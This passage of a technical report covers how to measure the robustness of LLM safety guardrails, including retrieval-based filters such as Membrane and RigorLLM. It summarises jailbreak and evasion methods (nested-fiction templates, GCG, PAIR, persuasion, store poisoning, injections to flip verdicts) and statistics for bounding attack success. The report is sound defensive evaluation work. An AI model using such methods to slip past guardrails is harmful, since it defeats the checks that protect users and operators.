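The public templates show why the worst case per request matters. Bassani and Sanchez tried 84 of them on 100 requests, and Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 10% of the resulting prompts on average. That is the expected success rate for an attacker who tries one template at random. But at least one template worked for each request, so an attacker who tried all 84 would have gotten every request past the guardrail.

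Granite Guardian seems much better in several rows, partly because it tends to flag any unusual text. It blocked 45% of *harmless* prompts placed in the jailbreak templates, compared with 8% for Llama Guard 3 8B. The two blocked 1% and 0% of unaltered harmless prompts, so an ordinary false refusal test would have found almost no difference. A fair comparison would adjust their thresholds until both blocked the same share of harmless requests, including altered ones.

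Granite Guardian had probably also learned some familiar attacks. Its miss rate rose from 2% to 52% when Bassani and Sanchez reworded the nested-fiction template but kept its logic. They warn against treating the good results as evidence of general robustness, since the 100 prompts were unusually blatant. The study also didn't check whether a chatbot would have answered the prompts.

ShieldGemma missed 28% of the unaltered prompts and 33% under the nested-fiction attack, so the attack added little. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) separates the attack's effect from existing misses by counting attack success only among cases that the classifier gets right without an attack. Evaluations should also report the miss rate without an attack, because otherwise a guardrail that already misses most harmful requests could look robust. The study also reports how often an attack changes a verdict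 while the classifier remains at least 70% confident, which matters to operators who send only uncertain verdicts to human reviewers.

### False alarms that an attacker causes

An attacker can also make a guardrail refuse harmless requests from other people. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered ordinary photographs so that image guardrails flagged them as unsafe. In their scenario, the attacker posts the pictures online, and the guardrail then blocks requests from people who include them. The attacker has a copy of the guardrail but doesn't know what those people will type.

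Shi and colleagues tested four guardrails with an attack that changed each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255. The attack succeeded 95% to 99% of the time with the prompts used to build it, and 76% to 86% of the time with realistic user requests that were not. Testing only with the first set would have overstated the danger.

The guardrails accepted the unaltered pictures, so a test without an attack would have found no problem. A report therefore needs two false refusal rates, one for normal traffic and one under attack.

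Pictures made for one guardrail fooled the others less than 4% of the time, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the guardrails' different image encoders. None of the four guardrails retrieves stored examples, but the attack moves a picture's embedding towards those of unsafe pictures, so it might also work on an image guardrail that retrieves examples by embedding.

### What a run without successes proves

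Suppose an attack fails in all n trials. If the trials are independent and the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a success | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
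| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

Even if the 60 failed attacks on SED were fully independent, they would be consistent with a success rate of nearly 5%. An upper bound below 1% on the success rate requires 299 trials with no successes, or 473 with one. Each category of harm needs its own trials, so a bound below 1% in each of ten categories requires at least 2,990.

When some attacks succeed, the tester should give an interval. The usual textbook formula works poorly near 0% and 100%, and after 60 failures it gives an interval of exactly 0% to 0%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, therefore uses the Wilson interval:

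(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, and z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. If 12 of 200 attacks succeed, p is 6% and the interval is 3.5% to 10.2%.

Comparing two guardrails takes more trials. If their true rates are 5% and 10%, a tester needs about 430 requests per guardrail for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same requests for both usually reduces that number.

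### Many attempts on one request

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without any jailbreak. An LLM grader found no successes when the model answered each request once, but found at least one success for half of the requests when it answered each 100 times.

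The formula gives the wrong overall rate if some requests are easier than others. An average success rate of 1% might mean that every request has a 1% chance of succeeding per attempt, so 63% of them succeed within 100 attempts. Or one request in ten might have a 10% chance and the rest none, so only 10% ever succeed.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate this variation from data. They made 100 attempts on each of 159 requests, fitted a standard curve (a Beta distribution) to the success rates of individual requests, and predicted the result of 1,000 attempts:

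success after N attempts = 1 − (1 − success after n attempts) · (n/N)^α

α comes from the fitted curve. If 70% of requests get past the guardrail within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the predicted share for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.3 · 0.1^0.3, or 85%.

Over twelve combinations of attack, model and grader, these predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. The simple formula, applied to each request's observed rate, was off by 12 points. It assigns a success rate of zero to a request with no successes in 100 attempts, so it predicts that further attempts will never succeed.

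Allowing more attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

Success rates are comparable only when each attack is allowed the same number of responses per request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that reported a success rate of 89% for an attack allowed 392 responses per request and 31% for an attack allowed one. Testers should also send the unaltered requests as many times as the attack is allowed. When Chouldechova and colleagues did this with 50 responses per request, at a setting that makes the model's word choices very random, they got a success rate of 83% without any jailbreak.

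### Attackers who search outside the sample

The bounds above apply only to attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. Suppose a tester draws 299 attacks at random from a pool of 100,000 and all of them fail. The tester can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the pool would work. But if 100 attacks in the pool work, a test of this size has a 74% chance of missing them all. An attacker who searches by score doesn't draw at random and may find one of the 100 quickly.

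The attacker can also write an attack that isn't in the pool, and the calculation gives no bound for such attacks, however many trials the tester runs. Granite Guardian's 2% miss rate on nested fiction didn't apply to the reworded template. The guard that Kanwat retrained also did well on fixed attacks but failed against a guided search.

A tester can apply the formula to an adaptive attack by counting the whole search on one request as a single trial. If the search fails on all 299 randomly chosen requests, it would probably succeed on fewer than 1% of similar requests. This bound doesn't apply to a better search or a larger budget, so the report has to state the search method, the budget and the source of the requests next to it.

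### Repeated runs and random answers

Many attacks and models make random choices, so testers often repeat a test with several seeds, the numbers that start the random choices. *The Great Pretender* (2026) ran 1,000 prompts with five seeds each and calculated its intervals as if these were 5,000 independent trials. But results for the same prompt tend to agree. If ρ is the correlation between them and m the number of runs per prompt, then

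effective number of trials = total trials / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 5,000 runs give as much information as about 1,667 independent trials. If repeated runs always give the same result, that number falls to 1,000. Similarly, 60 failures could come from six attempts on each of ten requests. If attempts on the same request always have the same outcome, the upper bound is 26% instead of 4.9%.

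A cluster bootstrap doesn't require an estimate of ρ. The tester draws requests at random with replacement, keeps all the attempts on each one, recalculates the success rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range of the middle 95% of these rates. The bootstrap doesn't help when every attack failed, because every redrawn sample then also has a rate of zero. The tester should instead use the formula for zero successes, with the number of requests, not attempts, as the sample size.

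A deployed chatbot or guardrail may also respond differently to the same text each time. Testers should use the settings that customers get, because switching off randomness can hide failures that repeated attempts would find. They need more than a few repeats to check which label a guardrail usually gives a text. By the calculation in *Breaking the Assumptions*, five identical labels out of five are too few to establish, at the usual 95% level, that the guardrail gives that label more than half the time, but six out of six are enough.

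### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The choice of grader can matter more than any of this. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96.0% when every answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when an LLM graded the content. In a sample from one model, 31 of 50 answers only translated the request back into English.

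If a tester knows a grader's error rates, they can correct for them. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of jailbreaks over long conversations, the grader wrongly flagged 15 of 157 cases that people had labelled harmless (9.6%) and missed 18 of 122 that they had labelled harmful (14.8%). Let a be the false alarm rate and b the miss rate. Then

measured rate = (1 − b) · true rate + a · (1 − true rate)

true rate = (measured rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

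If this grader marks 40 of 200 requests as successes, with one answer each, the measured rate is 20% and the corrected rate is (0.200 − 0.096) / (1 − 0.096 − 0.148), or about 14%.

The correction adds uncertainty because the error rates are estimated from 279 cases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that accounts for this. Here it runs from about 5% to 23%, compared with 15% to 26% for the Wilson interval around the uncorrected figure. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, combines the same correction with a cluster bootstrap, which suits repeated attempts.

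This grader can't measure low success rates well. Even if no attack worked, it would mark about 9.6% of attacks as successful. If it marked only 5% as successful, the formula would give a negative rate, which means chance or different error rates must have affected the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the formula divides by a number close to zero.

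A grader that reports no successes needs checking too. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a measured rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have labelled some of the data. If human labels show that the grader catches 85% of harmful answers, 299 trials without a flag put an upper bound of about 1.2% on the true rate. If it catches only 20%, the bound is 5%. Both bounds assume that the catch rate is known exactly.

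The tester has to measure the grader's errors on answers from the attack and system being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on each of two systems actually succeed 50% of the time. The grader is 80% accurate on both systems but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four graders with 6,642 human labels and found that the graders' average accuracy on answers to attacks was only slightly better than chance. Accuracy on all answers would probably be higher, because people labelled only answers that another grader had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals.

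Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to raise a false alarm. With a false alarm rate of 9.6% per answer and independent errors, a safe system would appear to give harmful answers to 63% of requests after ten attempts each. A person should therefore confirm at least one harmful answer for every request counted as a successful attack, and check a random sample of the apparently unsuccessful attacks for harmful answers that the grader missed.

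## What evidence is enough to call such a guardrail robust?

A confidence interval covers only attacks like those in the test, so how much an operator can claim also depends on who designed the attacks, what they knew and how hard they tried. The table sorts the evidence into five levels. The numbers in its example claims are invented.

| Level | Test | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Static tests | Fixed attacks, written without any feedback from the guardrail | "It blocked 95% of these attacks." |
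| 2. Generic optimised attacks | A standard algorithm that gets feedback from the whole system but ignores the guardrail's design | "This algorithm succeeded on 8% of requests within 500 queries." |
| 3. Adaptive attacks by the designers | Attacks that the guardrail's own developers built for it, including its retrieval step | "Our best attack succeeded on 12% of requests within this budget." |
| 4. Independent adaptive and human testing | Outside experts who have the design, the code and the scores | "Outside experts with full information succeeded on 15% of requests in 200 hours." |
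| 5. Proof against a bounded attacker | A mathematical guarantee that covers every attack within a stated limit | "No change to three or fewer stored entries can alter this verdict." |

Many developers optimise attacks only against the chatbot, then send the finished prompts to the guardrail. This is still a static test of the guardrail, because no attack used its verdicts.

Developers who attack their own guardrail know it well, but when testing it they may overlook the same weakness they overlooked when building it. They also have an incentive to stop testing early. Level 4 addresses both problems.

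Each route of attack needs its own evidence level, because strong evidence on one route doesn't make up for weak evidence on another. For example, a guardrail could have a proof about changes to its example store (level 5) but only static tests of reworded queries (level 1).

### Why tests can't prove robustness

A claim of robustness is about the best possible attack, but a test measures only the best attack that someone found. Leaving sampling error aside,

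success rate of best attack found ≤ success rate of best possible attack ≤ proven bound

If the designers' best attack succeeds 12% of the time, the best possible attack within the same budget succeeds at least 12% of the time. If outside experts reach 30%, that minimum rises to 30%. If they can't beat 12%, we can be more confident that the true figure is close to 12%, but without a proof it could still be as high as 100%.

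The 2025 study of twelve defences showed that the gap can be very large. In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a case study of a similar problem in monitors, where the choice of attack can make an evaluation misleading.

A proof does set a maximum, but only under its assumptions. The voting guarantee described earlier, for example, doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the query. A proof about queries would need a limit on rewording, such as three changed characters, but real attackers can rewrite the whole request.

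The voting guarantee also assumes that the search returns the k nearest entries. Guo and colleagues note that retrieval systems often use approximate search, which is faster but can miss some of these entries. An operator who relies on the guarantee therefore has to use exact search or extend the proof to cover approximate search.

### How far have published tests gone?

The developers of five guardrails that search stored examples have published robustness tests. In all five main tests, the attacks were finalized before they reached the guardrail.

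Chen and colleagues tested Class-RAG with eight automatic text edits. These changed capitalization, inserted punctuation, spaces or extra text, merged or split words, swapped in similar-looking characters, and simulated typing errors. The edits did not use Class-RAG's verdicts or retrieved examples.

Class-RAG's area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.938 across the unaltered prompts and the eight edits, compared with 0.908 for the same Llama model fine-tuned without retrieval. On prompts from outside the training distribution, the gap almost disappeared, at 0.920 against 0.915, and Class-RAG did worse than the plain model on merged and split words. The test therefore supports a modest claim about accidental or crude changes to the text, but not the paper's broader claim that Class-RAG is "more robust against adversarial attack". The score also averages over all thresholds, so it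 doesn't show how many edited prompts would get through at the threshold an operator uses.

*RigorLLM* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) looks much stronger at first. It takes a weighted average of the outputs of a nearest-neighbour classifier and Llama Guard. The researchers tested it on 100 harmful requests with adversarial text added, using three strings from the gradient-based attack GCG and a separate text for each request from AutoDAN. RigorLLM detected 99 or 100 of the requests each time, while Llama Guard alone detected between 65 and 79.

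But the algorithms had optimised these texts to make the chatbots Vicuna, Guanaco and Llama 2 comply, not to get past RigorLLM. Most of the improvement came from the nearest-neighbour part, since removing it lowered detection to between 72% and 81%, while removing Llama Guard made no difference. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the added text changes a request's embedding only slightly.

An attack on RigorLLM would try to move that embedding. The embeddings come from the internal activations of Llama Guard, which anyone can download, so an attacker could measure the distances privately. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that strong adaptive attacks might succeed and leave them to future work. This part of their evaluation also used only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how often RigorLLM refuses harmless text with similar strings attached.

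Guo and colleagues evaluated ADRAG on ten fixed benchmarks. In one experiment, on a hate-speech dataset where 71% of the retrieved context was misleading, ordinary training with retrieved examples lowered the F1 score from 0.528 to 0.471. Their method of corrupting the retrieved entries during training, described earlier, brought it back up to 0.516. This is useful evidence about entries that mislead by chance, but an attacker would choose worse ones.

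GuardrailAgent was tested on ten types of attack. Five use optimisation or feedback, and these targeted the chatbot. The guardrail's store already held prompts made with two of the five, GCG and PAIR, so neither was a new kind of attack. Even so, the guardrail caught only 70% to 77% of the PAIR prompts, which an attacker LLM rewrites repeatedly.

Chang and colleagues also ran two small adaptive tests. The paraphrasing test described earlier targeted retrieval, but it stopped as soon as a prompt got past the similarity threshold. The other test appended five standard prompt injections meant to make the input check answer "uncertain". None did so reliably, but the most effective one lowered the detection rate from 93.1% to 85.9%. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop to the injections making the prompt less similar to the stored material. Lowering similarity is still a way past the input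 check, though not the one they were testing, and a stronger test would have optimised it further.

Choi and colleagues tested Membrane against six published attacks, including PAIR and a method that uses persuasion. They had a large model write the attacks against the unguarded chatbot, then gave every defence the same prompts. This makes the comparison between defences fair, but the attacks could not adapt to Membrane. On the AgentHarm tasks for agents, Membrane still let through 53% of the persuasion attacks, 44% of the PAIR attacks and 43% of the AutoDAN-Turbo attacks.

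Membrane's store had also learned from other examples of the same attack methods. In a separate experiment, Choi and colleagues left one attack method at a time out of the learning data. The table shows the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded.

| Attack | Method included in learning | Method left out |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 22.3% | 46.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 20.5% | 32.8% |
| PAIR | 16.0% | 17.2% |
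| Reversed characters or words | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| Request nested in a technical task | 0.3% | 13.4% |

The store in the second column was also built from only 28 harmful requests instead of 80, so its smaller size may explain part of the difference. Either way, the near-zero rates in the first column don't apply to methods absent from the store's examples.

| Guardrail | Target of any optimisation in the main test | Did an attack target retrieval? | Level reached |
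|---|---|---|---|
| Class-RAG | None | No | 1 |
| RigorLLM | Other chatbots | No | 1 |
| ADRAG | Not this guardrail | No | 1 |
| GuardrailAgent | The chatbot, for five of ten attack types | Yes, in a small separate test | 1, with a weak 3 |
| Membrane | The chatbot | Only by poisoning the store | 1 for queries, a limited 3 for poisoning |

None of the five papers reports an independent test with full disclosure or a proof.

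### "Not tested" and "broken" are different results

The table doesn't show that any of these guardrails is broken. To break one, an attacker has to stay within the stated threat model and succeed clearly more often than the developers claimed. The record of similar defences is good reason to expect that some of the five would fail, but we can't infer from it which ones or how badly.

A guardrail can withstand some attacks and fail against others. In the poisoning test described earlier, Membrane withstood attempts to get harmful requests through but not all attempts to cause false refusals. It was not tested against an attacker who also has the verdict model's prompt. A report that calls Membrane "robust to poisoning" omits both the false refusals and the untested attack.

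### What official guidance asks for

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers of advanced models:

- State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
- List the safeguards.
- Collect evidence that they work.
- Plan regular reassessments.
- Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

Static tests, red-teaming (organised attempts to break a system) and automated attacks all count as evidence. AISI recommends that third parties either gather evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. The steps include no pass mark, so a developer could follow them with level 1 evidence if it could justify calling that sufficient. The five levels could help a reviewer judge that justification.

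A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for an imaginary developer of an AI assistant. They accept that some attacks will succeed, but argue that the expected harm stays below a threshold because attacks take too much effort.

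The developer gives a red team a set of harmful requests and records how many each member gets answered over time. It then has to defend the assumptions that the requests are representative, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and that the testers are more skilled on average than the expected attackers. Those attackers are people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer has to argue separately that the assistant doesn't add the same kind of risk through anyone else.

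*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) recommends a red team separate from the designers. Because real attackers may put in much more effort than the red team, it also recommends giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or looser thresholds. This is close to level 4. For a guardrail with a retrieval step, full knowledge is more useful than a looser threshold, which makes every attack easier but doesn't imitate an attacker who changes which examples the search returns.

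The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on the misuse of AI models, NIST AI 800-1. In comments on the draft, CDT (2024), a civil liberties group, asked for guidance on documenting how robust guardrails are and explaining the uncertainty in those measurements. It also wanted red teams to learn common ways around safeguards and to test models in realistic deployment conditions.

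GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them. It recommends that companies report false alarm rates on harmless prompts and give results for each major deployment, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. GovAI also outlines "safeguard levels", which would rate how well a deployment's protections hold up against different kinds of attacker. The five levels in this report rate the evidence instead, so a deployment could get a high safeguard level on weak evidence.

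### What outside testers found in deployed systems

Some AI companies now give outside testers much of the access that level 4 calls for. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic describes giving government red teams direct access to its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. (CAISI is NIST's centre for testing AI.) Anthropic also found that long collaborations uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did.

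OpenAI gave AISI similar access to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The testers could use versions of the models without refusal training and read the safety monitor's reasoning. They found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, which led OpenAI to make fixes.

Attackers kept succeeding in 2026. In February, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team had recently got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT after about six hours.

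Nothing in these accounts indicates that the classifiers search an example store, so the accounts aren't evidence about retrieval. They do show what to expect from level 4 testing. Well-funded safeguards still failed against experts after several rounds of outside testing, and the developers could reasonably claim only that breaking them took hours of skilled work.

### Would this standard reject useful filters?

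None of the five guardrails in the table has enough evidence to be called robust. An operator could object that this standard dismisses filters that do a lot of good. The six published attacks on HarmBench succeeded 77% to 94% of the time without a guardrail and 0% to 22% of the time with Membrane, so Membrane would stop many people who copy attacks from the internet. Independent testing is also expensive, and a small company that can't afford it might deploy no guardrail.

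The objection is a good argument for using such filters, but the levels only limit what operators may claim about them. An operator can deploy Membrane on level 1 evidence and say that it blocks most of six known attacks. Choi and colleagues similarly recommend Membrane as one layer among several, and warn that treating its "safe" verdict as an assurance of safety is misuse.

How much evidence an operator needs also depends on what would happen if the guardrail failed. Static tests and a false refusal rate are enough for a music app that wants fewer offensive playlists. A company needs level 4 evidence if its main justification for releasing a model with dangerous abilities is that a guardrail will contain them.

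Even a modest filter with an example store needs one adaptive test, even if its operator makes only a limited claim about jailbreaks. Before accepting outside material into the store, the operator should test whether an attacker can use it to cause false refusals.

### Claiming a higher attack cost

A guardrail is robust if attacks within a given budget rarely succeed. An operator who can't show this may still be able to show how much more time, money or skill an attacker needs because of the guardrail. The guardrail can make attacks harder in this way even if every determined attacker eventually gets through.

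Clymer and colleagues show how to turn the extra time into an estimate of risk. In a simplified version, let s(t) be the share of attackers who will spend t hours on a harmful project, p(t) their chance of success after t hours with an unprotected chatbot, and c the hours they lose to the safeguards. Then

chance of success = sum of s(t) · p(t − c) over all values of t

Suppose 80% of attackers will spend 100 hours and 20% will spend 300. Without safeguards, their chances of success are 2% and 10%, so the average is 1.6% + 2.0% = 3.6%. If the safeguards use up 60 hours of each attacker's time, the two groups have 40 and 240 useful hours left. If their chances then fall to 0.5% and 8%, the average is 0.4% + 1.6% = 2.0%.

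The safeguards cut the risk by almost half, but the most patient attackers now account for four-fifths of what remains. The operator should also subtract the risk that would exist without the chatbot. If these attackers would succeed 1% of the time anyway, the chatbot adds 2.6 percentage points without safeguards and 1.0 with them.

In practice, p(t) and s(t) rest largely on expert judgement. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the model as one possible path, with assumptions that developers should keep revising. Testers can best measure the time attackers lose to the safeguards, but a single average isn't enough. Davies describes an AI model that AISI's team took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones, so saying that it "takes five hours to break" would be wrong for most kinds of harm.

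Sharing a jailbreak also reduces the effort per attacker. If one expert spends 40 hours finding a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people use it before the operator blocks it, that averages 2.4 minutes per person. The operator can add the jailbreak to the example store, but if the expert can reword it in ten minutes to get through again, the update delays attackers by only ten minutes.

A cost claim therefore needs:

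- the cost of getting the same harmful answers without the guardrail
- the cost for an attacker who knows the design, in hours, money and queries, for each category of harm
- the fastest tester's result as well as the median
- the cost of a second request once the first has worked, and of copying a published jailbreak
- the time the operator takes to notice and block a jailbreak, and the time an attacker then needs to get around the block
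- a reason to think that the likely attackers won't pay the higher cost

### A checklist, and when to test again

Before calling a guardrail robust, an operator should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

- Does the claim name the attacker profile, the attack budget and the kinds of harm?
- Does it give the level of evidence separately for reworded queries, changes to the store and the write path?
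- Did someone optimise attacks against the whole system, including retrieval, and count only joint successes?
- Did outside experts with the design, code and scores try to break it?
- Does the report give the false refusal rate, both in normal use and under attack?
- Does it list what nobody has tested?
- Does it give the date and the exact version of every part, including the store?

Test results hold only for the version the testers attacked. When Chen and colleagues gave Class-RAG a different encoder, its average score in the text-edit test fell from 0.938 to 0.912. On prompts from outside the training distribution, its score fell to 0.901, below that of the model without retrieval. Adding examples to the store raised Class-RAG's score on edited I2P++ prompts from 0.235 to 0.677. When Chang and colleagues switched GuardrailAgent from GPT-4.1-mini to Gemini-2.5-flash, the input check's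 detection rate fell from 93.1% to 85.6%.

| Change | Why old results may no longer hold | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Every distance changes, and so do the possible collisions | Evasion and collision attacks, then the whole system |
| k | The attacker has to displace or plant a different number of entries | Retrieval replacement, poisoning, then the whole system |
| Threshold | Both error rates change | Both error rates, then a new adaptive search |
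| Verdict model or its prompt | It may rely on the examples more or less, or follow different instructions | Retrieval replacement, then the whole system |
| Store contents | Queries may retrieve different entries | Fixed queries at each update, and a full adaptive test after a set amount of change |
| Write path | Different people can influence the store | Poisoning, including attempts to cause false refusals |

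Some operators update their guardrail's store every day, so a full test after each change is impractical. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues faces a similar problem because it retrains its safeguards every 24 hours. Its red team keeps looking for weaknesses throughout the deployment, and the developer has to act before the estimated risk crosses the threshold. An operator could do the same on a smaller scale by deciding in advance how many new entries, or how large a change in results for a fixed set of queries, will trigger a full adaptive test.

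Rerunning earlier attacks after an update catches old weaknesses that return, but it is only a level 1 test of the new version, because those attacks targeted the old one.
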